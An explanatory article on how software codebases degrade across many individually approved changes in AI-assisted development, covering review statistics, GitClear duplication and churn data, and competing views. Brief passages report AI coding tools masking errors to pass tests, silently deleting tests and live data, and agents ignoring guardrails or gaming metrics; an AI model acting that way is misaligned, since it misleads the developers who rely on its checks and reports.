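# Codebase-wide quality erosion that per-change checks miss in AI-assisted development

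## What a check on one change can see

Software teams keep a program's source code, or codebase, in a shared repository and change it in small steps. Each change comes from a developer or a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human intervention. Tests, analysis tools and usually a colleague check the change, and if they find no problems, the team merges it into the codebase. A busy project repeats this thousands of times a year.

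Each of these per-change checks determines only whether one proposed change is accepted, so a codebase can become slower, more repetitive, more tangled and easier to attack even if every change passed. Software engineers have described this problem since the 1970s. Interest in it has revived because AI tools now write a large share of changes, and people disagree about whether codebases are deteriorating faster as a result.

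### From proposal to merge

Suppose the owners of an online shop want a student discount. A developer makes a separate working copy of the code, adds a function that computes the reduced price, calls it from the checkout page and opens a pull request, a request to merge the edit. The pull request shows the edit as a diff, which lists the lines added and removed, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. In this example, the diff is 60 lines long and the codebase has 200,000 lines.

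Tests usually run first, on a server that starts them automatically. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one its author wrote down, for example that a student with a basket of 100 euros should pay 90. Tests can catch problems well outside the change because teams run the old ones along with the new. A discount that breaks gift vouchers will fail a voucher test even if the diff never touches the voucher code. But tests check only behaviour, on inputs somebody thought of, and most return only a pass or fail. Clumsy code passes if it gets the right answer, and so does code that takes 21 seconds where it used to take 20, if the time limit is 30.

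Static analysis examines source code without running it. Type checkers check that functions are passed the right kind of data, linters look for untidy or suspicious patterns, and security scanners look for dangerous ones, such as inserting a customer's input directly into a database command. Some of these tools read the entire program, but on an old codebase a full scan can return thousands of warnings about code nobody is working on, so many teams have the tool report only problems on new or edited lines.

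Then a colleague reads the diff, asks questions, may ask for changes, and approves it. A reviewer can judge things no tool has a rule for, such as whether the shop already has a discount function. But the reviewer has to remember that function, because the diff won't show it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises research from before coding agents, which describes review as demanding work limited by attention. The size of a change and how it is spread across files affect both the reviewer's load and how well they detect defects, according to that research. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team.

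### Properties of the whole

A global property is a property of the whole codebase, or of its history, that nobody can determine from a single change. Examples are the program's speed, its exposure to attack, and how closely the dependencies between its parts still match the designers' intent. Four further terms need more explanation because most of the evidence on decline uses them.

Duplication means that the same or nearly the same logic is present in more than one place, and each copy is called a clone. Some clones are exact copies, apart from spacing or comments. Others have renamed variables or a few added or removed lines. Clones can also do the same job without sharing any text, for example when one programmer totals a basket with a loop and another asks the database for the sum. Detectors find exact copies by comparing text, and renamed ones by replacing every name with a placeholder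 before comparing. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same thing, so a duplication figure usually leaves out clones that share only their purpose. Clones can make code more expensive to change, because a developer who corrects a rounding error in one discount function must know that there is another. Some clones do no harm, and a few are sensible, such as when two rules happen to match now but will probably differ next year.

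Code churn is the share of newly written lines that developers rewrite or delete soon afterwards. GitClear, a company that analyses records of code edits, originally set the window at two weeks. If a team adds 1,000 lines and changes or deletes 70 of them within two weeks, churn is 7%. Churn can't be measured when a change is merged, because the later edits haven't happened yet. It is also ambiguous, because both hasty code that needs repair and a team's experiments raise it.

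Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its decision points plus one. A function with no branches or loops scores 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. A tool can compute this value for any function in the diff, and many linters reject functions above a set limit. But the distribution of complexity is a property of the whole codebase. It can be spread across many simple functions or concentrated in a few enormous ones. The benchmark SlopCodeBench tracks this concentration as "structural erosion".

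Technical debt is the extra future work created by a design or coding choice that is convenient now. It is more a judgement than a measurement. Tools that report debt in hours typically assign a repair time to each rule violation they find, so they omit any debt they have no rule for. Fowler, in *Technical Debt*, notes that practitioners regularly argue over which kinds of bad code count as technical debt.

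### How sound checks miss decline

Suppose that every check works as designed, with no false passes and no careless reviewers. Decline can still get through, in three ways.

Slowdowns too small to trigger an alarm can add up. Suppose each change to the shop's software slows it by 0.5%, and the team's speed test rejects any change that makes the program 2% slower than the previous version. A 2% threshold can be reasonable, because timings on a shared server can easily vary by a percent or so from run to run, and a tighter alarm would go off at random. Every change passes, but the slowdowns multiply. The program takes twice as long as it did at the start by the 139th change, and 1.005²⁰⁰, or about 2.7 times, as long by the 200th. If the team had compared each version with the original, the same 2% alarm would have gone off at the fourth change, since 1.005⁴ is just over 1.02. A limit on total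 deterioration since a fixed reference point is called a cumulative budget.

The example assumes that every change slows the program. If half of the changes made it 0.5% faster instead, the 200 changes would almost cancel out. Losses therefore accumulate only if changes make the code worse on average, and whether they do in real codebases is an empirical question.

In other cases the fault lies in how the new code relates to code outside the change. The 60 lines that add the student discount may be correct, readable and well tested, but if the shop already has a general discount function in another directory, the codebase now has two sets of discount rules. A developer may then apply the next change in tax law to only one of them. Security faults of this kind can be more serious. A function that deletes customer records without checking who is calling it is tolerable as long as only trusted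 code can reach it. A later change that exposes it to the internet may look like a routine new web address, and the reviewer can't see the vulnerability without also reading the function, which is outside the change. A stricter threshold would not catch these faults, but a check that reads more of the codebase sometimes would.

Finally, nobody may propose the work that the code needs, and then the checks have nothing to reject. Suppose the shop adds a student discount, then one for pensioners, then one for bulk orders, each as another "if" in the pricing function. Each time, this is the smallest correct edit. By the twelfth discount, somebody should replace the conditions with a table of rules. That would be refactoring, changing the structure of code without changing what it does, and no customer has asked for it. A reviewer can insist on it, but then the author of the twelfth change has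 to rework the previous eleven as well. Checks on changes also miss problems that arise when nobody touches the code. An outside library that was considered safe on the day of the merge may turn out to have a vulnerability, which leaves the shop easier to attack even though there is no change to check.

### An old problem

All of this happens to code that people write by hand. Meir Lehman studied IBM's programming process in the late 1960s, including the growth of the operating system OS/360, and summarized what he saw in laws of software evolution, three of them in 1974 and eight by 1996. The laws apply to programs that do a job in the real world and have to change with it. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* states that such a program needs continual adaptation or it becomes less satisfactory, and that its complexity increases as it evolves "unless work is done to maintain or reduce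 it". Lehman called that work anti-regressive and noted that it competes with growth for the same limited resources. This partly explains why nobody opens a pull request for the refactoring in the pricing example.

The debt metaphor comes from Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing investments. His team grew the program from a working prototype and rewrote its mature sections many times. Cunningham observed that immature code may work fine and be completely acceptable to the customer, but that "excess quantities will make a program unmasterable". A little debt speeds development if a rewrite promptly repays it. Until then, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Customer acceptance was the project's check on each change, and it could not show how much immature code had accumulated.

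In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) distinguish architectural erosion from architectural drift. Erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which they compare to removing load-bearing walls. Drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture. The changes break no rule, but the system loses coherence and clarity of form, which makes the architecture harder to see and much easier to violate. Many writers now use "architectural drift" for both, meaning any gradual departure of the code's structure and dependencies from the intended design.

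*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) is the account most relevant to who makes the changes. Parnas argues that programs age through "lack of movement", when their owners fail to adapt them to new needs, and through "ignorant surgery", when people who don't understand the original design concept alter them. After enough such alterations, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the product. Parnas also gives a reason why changes would tend to push in the same direction, as they must for their effects to accumulate. Programs grow because adding a feature as extra code takes less effort than reworking existing code, which has to be understood first. He lists slower performance among the consequences.

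These are arguments from experience, and the evidence for them is patchier than their fame suggests. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews four decades of attempts to test Lehman's laws. All nine lines of research on open-source software that it tabulates support continuing change and continuing growth. Eight count against increasing complexity, some only in part, and the one that supports it is a qualitative study. Several of the eight rely on a rather indirect argument from size alone, that complexity cannot be holding back a project whose growth keeps accelerating. The law is also hard to refute because it says complexity increases unless developers do anti-regressive work. One detailed study of the Linux operating system found that its score on a maintainability index improved over time, but Linux may be a project whose developers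 did that work. On that reading, decline is common but can be avoided with upkeep.

### What AI assistance alters

The most visible difference is volume. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reported that developers merged an average of 43.2 million pull requests a month. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) announced new highs, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) cites GitHub figures of 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the twelve months to September. That is about 108 million a month, or two and a half times the earlier rate if GitHub counted the same way both times. Many of these will belong to new projects, so the totals don't show how many more changes an existing codebase absorbs. Where the rate does rise, small losses accumulate faster, even if the loss per change stays the same. A team that merges ten changes a week takes 20 weeks to reach the 200 in the example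 above, while a team that merges 25 a week takes eight.

The share of pull requests that began as an agent's draft also rose, from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on public GitHub, found a visible sign of an agent on only 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests. The two figures are probably compatible, because many agents' drafts leave no public mark and GitHub can also count activity that outsiders can't see, but the gap shows how uncertain any outside count of "AI code" is. For what Parnas called ignorant surgery, the share of agent-drafted changes matters less than what the author of a change knows. A long-serving developer remembers part of the design, while an agent works from the request, the files it opens and any notes the project keeps for it. An agent can read far more code in a minute than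 a person can, so it isn't necessarily ignorant of the design, but much depends on whether it opens the file with the old discount function, which the person who requested the change may not have opened either.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Most of the difference in review between agent-written and human-written requests disappears when they are compared within the same repositories, so the 61% figure is easy to misread as a collapse of oversight.

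| Share of pull requests with | Agent-written, all repositories | Agent-written, repositories with both kinds | Human-written, the same repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Review by AI tools only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 16% | 30% | 31% |

So the headline figure largely reflects which projects use agents. Within the same repositories, though, the kind of attention does differ. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. Roughly another 9% dealt with other automation, such as commands to rerun the tests. The rest, which Duma and colleagues class as human review, include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) as well as real criticism.

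In the sample of Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. They contrast this with another study, which followed individual reviewers and found that the longer people worked with agents, the more they approved and the less they commented. Reviewing AI-generated code does not always take less effort, either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect more careful review or more problems to fix.

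Much of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the change. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reader of the agent's work, but less if the developer is in effect the author.

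## Four views of whether AI is eroding codebases

People who study AI-assisted development mostly accept that it has increased the amount of code teams produce, but they disagree about what this does to the codebase. Some think AI tools add code and do little to maintain it. Others blame the volume itself, or bad habits that teams already had. A third view is that tidy structure matters less once machines do the maintenance. A fourth is that teams lack checks on the codebase as a whole and could build them. Several people hold more than one of these views.

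### AI tools add code and neglect upkeep

Bill Harding, the chief executive of GitClear, made this case early, in *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024). At the start of 2024, the typical AI coding tool was an autocomplete, which proposed the next few lines as a developer typed. Harding and Kloster pointed out that such a tool only proposes additions and never suggests deleting a function or moving it to where other code could use it. They also saw a conflict of incentives, because the tool favours suggestions that developers are likely to accept, while maintainers want as little code to read as possible. They ended by asking "who's on the hook to clean up what's left afterward?"

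Their main warning sign was a fall in the share of changed lines that developers had moved. As a product grows, developers traditionally move working code out of one feature and into a shared module so that the next feature can call it. Edit records show this as moved lines. If developers move fewer lines and copy more, they are probably reusing less code.

The limits of autocomplete no longer explain much, because coding agents can delete, move and rewrite code across many files. Harding now blames the way models approach a task. "Every time you want something, AI creates a new package for it," he says in LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), and a team can end up with five similar but slightly different implementations of the same thing. He also thinks developers are neglecting old code while they build new features beside it.

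Another of his complaints concerns per-change checks. To write a function properly, a programmer has to work out which inputs it might receive and how to handle the bad ones. Writing code that never raises an error is quicker. Suppose the online shop's discount function receives a damaged customer record. It could stop with an error, or catch the error and charge the full price without reporting the problem. The second version is less likely to fail a test, but the student never learns why there was no discount. "AI strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect," Harding says. If he is right, the checks encourage code that hides its problems.

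*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), by a Carnegie Mellon University group that includes Hao He and Bogdan Vasilescu, compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that did not. Adopters produced code much faster for a month or two, but their code complexity and static analysis warnings rose and stayed high. The group describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which faster writing enlarges the codebase, a larger codebase holds more technical debt, and the debt slows later work. They also argue that the AI-assisted code was inherently more complex, because complexity rose more than project growth explains. They suspect training may be responsible, since it may reward models for passing tests and do little to reward readable code.

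"Self-reinforcing" may be the wrong word for this cycle. If debt slows the work that creates it, the cycle should partly slow itself down, unless a team that falls behind skips even more upkeep. The group also estimated that the extra debt was too small to cancel the gain in speed. They think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

In *AI Is still making code worse*, the software blogger Rob Bowley uses the study to dispute a common defence of the tools, that bad AI code comes from vague prompts and careless review. He replies that complexity rose across hundreds of projects even after allowing for how much code they added. "The tools are contributing to the problem, not merely reflecting user behaviour," he concludes. The study is evidence against the idea that a few careless users are to blame. But it measured how ordinary developers normally used Cursor,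 and careful teams may have done better. Its data also end in August 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

Bowley also fears a longer loop, in which models learn from public code, that code gets worse, and later models write even worse code. He raised this possibility in an earlier post, *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, where he also said that layoffs in the technology industry might explain some of the decline in GitClear's data. Later models have become far more capable, which is evidence against a general collapse but doesn't show whether their code is tidier.

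### AI amplifies what a team already does

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Harvey and DeBellis (2025), two members of the programme, summarise its main conclusion in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*: "AI doesn't fix a team; it amplifies what's already there." A team gets more out of AI if it has fast tests, clear workflows and a system whose parts can change independently; without them, it produces its usual problems faster.

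DORA found that AI adoption was still associated with less stable releases, meaning more deployments that fail or need an unplanned fix. In the report's foreword, the researcher Gene Kim says he has seen AI-assisted work lead to silently deleted tests, obviously broken features and even deleted data from live systems. He attributes such accidents to engineering instincts that no longer suffice. He compares the situation to someone who has only ever walked at four miles an hour having to drive a car at 50, and says that person will crash without practice. His remedy is training and better controls.

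In Kim's example, a pilot at Adidas, teams that worked on loosely connected parts of the system and got fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, while teams tied to the company's central business software saw little or no benefit. This is good evidence that the system a team works on and the speed of its feedback affect how much it gains from AI. It is little evidence about the state of the code, because the measures were commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features.

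In the DevOps Paradox podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), Viktor Farcic argues that the existing code shapes what an agent writes. An agent asked to add a feature reads how the team already does things and produces more of the same. If the tests are flaky, passing or failing at random, it writes more flaky tests. In the online shop, an agent that finds a table of discount rules would add a row, and an agent that finds twelve "if" statements would add a thirteenth. If he is right, an agent's output depends heavily on the code it starts from, which researchers can test more easily than a claim about a company's habits.

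Harding (2026) argues something close to this himself in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*. Developers who used AI heavily produced several times as much as those who didn't, but Harding found that most of the gap came from who the developers were and where they worked. "AI amplifies their habits," he wrote. Copied lines rose roughly in step with output, although churn rose considerably faster. He et al. also accept part of the argument. They attribute much of the rise in warnings to the growth of the codebases, and say that a project growing equally fast without Cursor might have collected as many warnings.

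The volume explanation counts against the claim that AI writes worse code than people do, but codebases could still decay faster when teams use AI. Small losses accumulate faster when a team merges more changes, even if each change is no worse than before.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI tools is harder for the next developer to extend. The two-stage experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first stage, some participants used AI tools to add a feature to a small web application and others worked without them. New participants then each extended a randomly assigned version without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI-assisted and unassisted versions in how long this took or in the quality of the final code.

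Borg and colleagues speculate that AI tools pull code towards standard patterns, which would make it less surprising to the next reader. They also found that the first developer's skill in Java affected the quality of the later code more than AI use did, which fits the amplifier argument quite well. But the experiment followed a single hand-off in a small program, used tools from before coding agents became common, and had too few participants to rule out modest effects. It is therefore evidence against the idea that each AI-assisted change leaves an obvious mess, but it provides very little evidence about the combined effect of hundreds of them. Borg and colleagues make the same distinction, warning that even if every file is easy to maintain, "the sheer code volume may undermine system-level maintainability".

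Faros, a company that sells engineering analytics, disputes the amplifier argument most directly. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses records from the tools of 22,000 developers, and reports that companies with strong engineering practices saw the same deterioration as other companies. Faros argues that DORA missed this because surveys capture how developers feel. By its account, developers feel faster because they are faster, and the bugs and incidents arrive months later.

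This is a fair criticism of surveys, but the Faros analysis has no comparison group of teams that limited their AI use. It compares each team's quarters of lowest AI use with its quarters of highest use, so anything else that changed over those two years could have contributed to the differences. Neither side measured the problems that most concern Harding, such as five versions of the same function in one codebase.

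### Structure matters less when machines do the maintenance

Under Bowley's post on the Carnegie Mellon study, a reader named Allan Kelly asked, "does code quality matter anymore?" and added, "If it is written, and maintained by these tools who cares?" He was raising the question, and expected to hear the argument that quality no longer matters mainly from people who don't write code. That argument deserves a better defence, and people who hold other views supply several of its premises.

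On this view, duplicated or tangled code costs money only when somebody has to understand and change it. Until now that has been a person with limited memory whose time is expensive. An agent can search a whole codebase for copies of a function in moments and make the same correction in each. In terms of Cunningham's debt metaphor, the interest has fallen, and the debt itself may also be easier to repay because an agent can do the rewriting. Both changes make it sensible to take on more debt, so a rise in duplication or complexity could be a reasonable choice.

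Harding supports the point about repayment. He wrote in January 2026 that heavy AI users refactor more because "AI lowers the cost of big changes". Faros suggests a similar explanation for the steep rise in churn it found. Teams may be replacing old systems that were previously too expensive to touch, but they may also be throwing away inadequate AI code, and Faros's data cannot distinguish the two. Researchers designed complexity metrics for code that people write and read, and He et al. say it isn't clear that the same scores should count against code that looks convoluted but that a machine can verify.

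The modest form of the argument is that teams can carry more technical debt because cleaning it up now takes little effort. The bolder form is that nobody need ever clean it up. Even the modest form requires somebody to order the cleanup, a difficulty Harding and Kloster foresaw in 2024. They wrote that an AI tool could learn to find code worth merging, but they questioned when anyone would run it, since executives who wouldn't schedule time for reducing debt would probably not adopt a cleanup tool either. Agents have since made cleanup easier, but it still doesn't happen unless someone requests it.

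The bolder form assumes that agents are largely unaffected by bad structure, and there are reasons to doubt that. If Farcic is right that an agent copies the patterns it finds, a messy codebase will lead it to write more messy code. He et al. suspect that complexity may raise costs later, when the AI fails on code that has become too complicated for it. Rewriting also remains risky, even if agents do it faster, because a safe replacement has to preserve what the old code did, including behaviour that customers rely on but no test covers.

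Borg and colleagues expect that developers will have to be able to change code by hand for the foreseeable future, and they worry about "cognitive debt", the loss of understanding when people leave the thinking to a tool. In a similar reply to Kelly, another reader granted that quality matters less in the short and medium term than developers believe, but expected trouble later, when bad code blocks growth or makes it hard to meet a new regulation.

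Even at its strongest, the argument covers only properties that matter because someone has to work on the code. It doesn't cover speed or security. A checkout page that takes ten seconds to load is just as slow for the customer when a machine maintains it, and an attacker can exploit an unprotected function regardless of who wrote it.

### Teams lack checks on the whole codebase

On this view, codebases may be getting worse, but weak controls are more to blame than the AI tools. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, quotes Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Gill argues that engineering time used to be expensive, so product managers decided carefully what to build before anyone wrote code. Now that anyone can turn an idea into code, he says, "review is the only gate left". In a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering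 leaders, only 14% said their organisation had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

Gill's diagnosis is plausible, but better review of each change is only part of a remedy. Quality can decline even when reviewers do their job perfectly, as the example of the 0.5% slowdowns showed. In his foreword, Kim argues that when AI speeds up development, the controls "must also speed up", and cites a rule from control theory that a controller must run at least twice as fast as the system it controls. But a faster check will also miss the decline if it measures the wrong thing. By contrast, Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, treats review as a bottleneck that engineering leaders need to get beyond.

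He and colleagues come closer to proposing checks on the codebase itself. They suggest that teams schedule refactoring whenever quality measures cross a threshold, and require more tests as the code grows. They also propose an AI tool that would offer fewer suggestions when a project's complexity or technical debt gets too high, so that developers have to consolidate before they generate more. Borg and colleagues want organisations to monitor all the code that enters their repositories, including the rate of cloning, with tools doing most of the monitoring because people couldn't keep up.

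Automated architecture tests apply the same idea to design. A team writes down a rule, for example that code for the shop's web pages may not access the payment database directly, and a program checks every dependency against it. The test runs on each change but checks the structure of the whole codebase. OpenAI has described using automated rules of this kind to maintain the architecture of a product whose code was written by agents. Bowley criticizes the tools but grants that "you can generate good quality code, with the right guardrails in place". He adds that agents sometimes ignore the guardrails. This is a reason to prefer rules that block a merge over written instructions to the agent.

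Faros rejects much of this approach. It says that adding reviewers or expanding quality assurance "treats the symptom", and that companies have to fix the problem while the AI is generating the code. The two approaches are less opposed than Faros suggests, because an agent that runs an architecture test as it works can fix violations before anyone proposes the change.

A harder objection is that people and agents can satisfy a measure without improving what it is meant to track. Farcic thinks developers already game every technical metric. An agent that has to keep each function below a complexity limit could split one bad function into four that make sense only when read together. This would improve the score but make the code harder to read.

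### Where the views part

Most of these views can be true at once. AI tools could write somewhat more convoluted code than people do, and much more of it. They could do the most damage in teams that never had time for upkeep, and better checks could still prevent much of that damage. He et al. believe something close to this. Only the claim that structure no longer matters is hard to reconcile with the other views, because it would make the decline mostly harmless.

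The oldest dispute is whether AI causes the decline at all. GitClear's trends coincide with the spread of AI tools, but also with layoffs and other changes in those years. Harding and Bowley think AI makes the code itself worse. If so, codebases built with AI should deteriorate by more than their growth explains. If the cause is instead the volume of code AI produces, a project that grows equally fast without AI should deteriorate about as much. The amplifier argument predicts that well-run teams suffer less. DORA agrees with this prediction, but Faros rejects it.

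Commercial and open-source codebases mix the work of people and machines, so it's hard to tell from them whether agents degrade their own code. Farcic's mechanism implies that agents do, since each untidy function becomes an example for the next. But an agent might also clean up the mess as it goes. The way to find out is to give an agent a long series of tasks on the same codebase, each starting from the code the last one left.

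People who think AI agents will make maintenance cheap disagree with nearly everyone else about whether degraded code makes later work harder. It might slow people but not agents, or the reverse, so both need testing. If agents work as quickly and reliably in tangled code as in tidy code, much of what GitClear measures is cosmetic. If they fail more often or need more attempts in tangled code, degradation still makes later work harder, even when agents do that work instead of people.

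Finally, people disagree about how far a team can enforce properties of the whole codebase. It is easy to write a rule that forbids a dependency or limits how slow a page may become, but much harder to write one against two functions that do the same thing with different code, or against a design that has gradually stopped making sense. Optimists think agents can take over some of this judgement. Sceptics expect agents to learn to satisfy whatever the rule measures, and managers to waive the rule when a deadline approaches.

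## Duplication and churn in industry commit data

Much of the evidence that AI is increasing code duplication comes from GitClear's edit records, which start in 2020, before AI coding tools were common. Since then, developers have moved less code, copied more, and rewritten more code soon after writing it. These trends are steep and the samples are large, but GitClear has changed its measures from one report to the next, and the only link to AI in its early reports is timing.

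### How GitClear sorts changed lines

Developers save their edits to a repository in batches called commits, and the repository records each commit as lines removed and lines added. If a developer moves ten lines from one file to another, the record shows ten removals and ten additions, just as it would if the developer had deleted old code and written new code. GitClear's software matches removed lines with added ones and sorts every changed line into a category. The table gives the definitions Harding and Kloster used and each category's share of changed lines in the first and last years of their data.

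| Category | Lines that count | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | New lines that are not edits of existing ones | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Deleted | Lines removed and not restored for at least two weeks | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| Moved | Lines cut and pasted, unchanged, into another file or function | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Copied and pasted | Identical lines in several files or functions within one commit | 8.3% | 10.5% |
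| Updated | Existing lines altered by about three words or fewer | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| Find and replace | The same text swapped in three or more places | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Trivial changes, such as extra spaces, don't count. Churn is a separate measure because a line in almost any category can churn. Churn rose from 3.3% to 5.5% over the same years.

GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring because developers often move code to share it. If the code for an online shop's student discount contains a few lines that round prices to whole cents, and a new pensioner discount needs the same rounding, a careful developer moves those lines into a shared file.

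Moved lines are a reasonable but rough measure of refactoring. Replacing the shop's twelve discount conditions with a table of rules is also refactoring, but it would appear as deleted and added lines. The same would happen if an agent rewrote a function while moving it. If agents tend to refactor by rewriting, moved lines could fall even as refactoring increases. Conversely, a developer who splits a long file into three arbitrary pieces moves many lines without improving the design.

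The copied category has a larger gap, because it covers only lines repeated within a single commit. If a developer pasted a second copy of the rounding code into the pensioner discount, GitClear would count those lines as added, since the originals arrived in an earlier commit. Harding and Kloster acknowledged this and guessed that the true amount of copying might be twice what they measured.

### Four reports, several measures

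GitClear followed this first report with *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), then Harding's January 2026 comparison of AI users and non-users. The latest study, which LeadDev described in July 2026, is a joint project with GitKraken, a maker of developer tools.

| Published | Data | Comparison | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 153 million changed lines, 2020–2023 | Year by year | Churn up from 3.3% to 5.5%, moved lines down from 25.0% to 16.9% |
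| Early 2025 | 211 million changed lines, 2020–2024 | Year by year | More copied lines than moved lines for the first time |
| January 2026 | 2,172 developer-weeks, September to December 2025 | Regular AI users with non-users | 4.2 times the output, 4.1 times the copied lines, 9.4 times the churned lines |
| Mid-2026 | 623 million code changes, 2023–2026 | 2026 with 2023 | Duplication up 81%, moved code down 70%, updates to old code down 74%, error masking up 47% |

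Harding and Kloster also published a forecast for 2024, made by having GPT-4 fit a curve to the earlier years. It put moved lines at 13.4%, but the actual share fell below 10%. Bowley reports a 44% drop in a single year, which implies a share of about 9.5%. *The copilot paradox* (Maric, 2026) reports that copied lines reached 12.3%. Copying overtook moving mainly because the share of moved lines fell by about 15 percentage points from 2020, while the share of copied lines rose by only about four.

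The 2025 report also introduced a different measure of duplication, which counts blocks of five or more repeated lines, so published figures for the same study vary widely. The share of copied lines had risen by about half since the start of the decade, while GitClear's page advertises "4x more code cloning" and LeadDev's *How AI generated code compounds technical debt* (2025) reports an eightfold increase in repeated blocks during 2024. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* dates the study's data to 2021–2025 and says copied code rose from 8% to 18% of changes. The report's abstract says the data ended in December 2024, so the 18% may be one of the report's projections for 2025.

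The mid-2026 study measures change from 2023, the year Harding and Kloster saw the damage accelerate, although LeadDev calls that starting point "pre-AI". By then, moved lines' share of changes had already fallen by about a third from its 2020 level. If the new study defines moved lines as the old one did, a further fall of 70% would leave them at roughly 5% of changes.

This study also tracks "legacy refactoring", which is updating or removing code that nobody has touched for more than a year, and error masking, which is the density of code that hides errors, a habit Harding blames on AI tools. "Functional connectivity", the number of calls to other functions in new commits, fell by 35%. This drop may be better evidence of declining reuse than moved lines, because programmers reuse an existing function by calling it.

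Some of the trends may be levelling off. Harding told LeadDev it was encouraging that duplication "didn't increase as much" and that churn had risen only somewhat. His slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) showed duplication up 80% in October 2025. If that figure has the same base year as the 81% in the later study, duplication barely changed in the months between. But the slides showed refactoring down 50%, a smaller drop than in the later study, so on the same assumption refactoring was still falling quickly.

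### When a share falls but the work does not

Most of these figures are shares, which can fall even when the amount of work they measure stays the same. Suppose a team changes 100 lines a week, 25 of which are moved lines. It then starts using an AI tool and adds 150 more new lines a week, but refactors as much as before. The 25 moved lines are now out of 250, so their share falls from 25% to 10%. This is very similar to the fall GitClear reported between 2020 and 2024.

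Growth in new code cannot fully explain why moved lines lost share between 2020 and 2023. On its own, that growth would also have reduced the shares of deleted and updated lines, but both rose. For every 100 lines that developers deleted, they moved 128 in 2020 but only 80 in 2023.

Developers could still have moved as many lines as before if other kinds of change grew enough to raise the total number of changed lines by 48% between 2020 and 2023, and to about 2.6 times its 2020 level by 2024. GitClear's list of research includes an estimate that the median developer's productivity rose by only 9% between 2022 and 2025. That estimate isn't based on a count of lines, and AI may have inflated the line count much more. But if the number of changed lines grew anywhere near that slowly, developers did move less code.

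Dilution would still be of some concern. In the example, the codebase grows much faster while the team does the same amount of consolidation, so each new line gets less upkeep.

The figures on old code have the same weakness. Harding and Kloster found that the share of revised lines that were more than a month old fell from 25.5% in 2022 to 19.4% in 2023. A team that writes more new code has more new code to correct, which lowers the share of old code among its revisions. If the 74% fall in legacy refactoring is also a fall in share, it could have happened with no reduction in work on old code, but only if total changes nearly quadrupled. Having more young companies in the sample could also lower the share, because they have little code more than a year old.

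### From timing to measured AI use

Harding and Kloster assumed Copilot's prevalence instead of measuring anyone's use of AI. They set it at zero in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and calculated a correlation of 0.98 with churn. This is weak evidence, because with so few yearly figures almost anything that was rising will correlate strongly with churn. The calendar year itself has a correlation of 0.95 with churn over those three years.

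The mid-2026 study identifies AI-assisted commits, which made up a quarter of the total, according to LeadDev. That makes it hard to blame the whole fall in moved code on AI-written code. Suppose unassisted commits had the same share of moved lines as in 2023 and AI-assisted commits had none. Moved code would then fall by 25% if AI-assisted commits held a quarter of all changed lines. For it to fall by 70%, they would have to hold at least 70%.

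AI-assisted commits may be much larger than other commits, or GitClear may miss a lot of AI use. The one-quarter share may also be an average over several years, with a higher share in 2026. Otherwise, people must be moving less code in their unassisted work too. The rise in duplication is easier to explain, since AI-assisted commits would need to contain only about 4.2 times the 2023 level of duplication.

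AI use may well go undetected, because many authors don't disclose it. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used packages for explicit signs of AI, such as commits that list an AI tool as co-author. The share of commits with such a sign rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. That is far below the quarter GitClear reported, though the two figures cover different projects. Any group of supposedly human commits from 2026 probably includes some that AI wrote, which would make the difference between the human and AI groups look smaller than it is.

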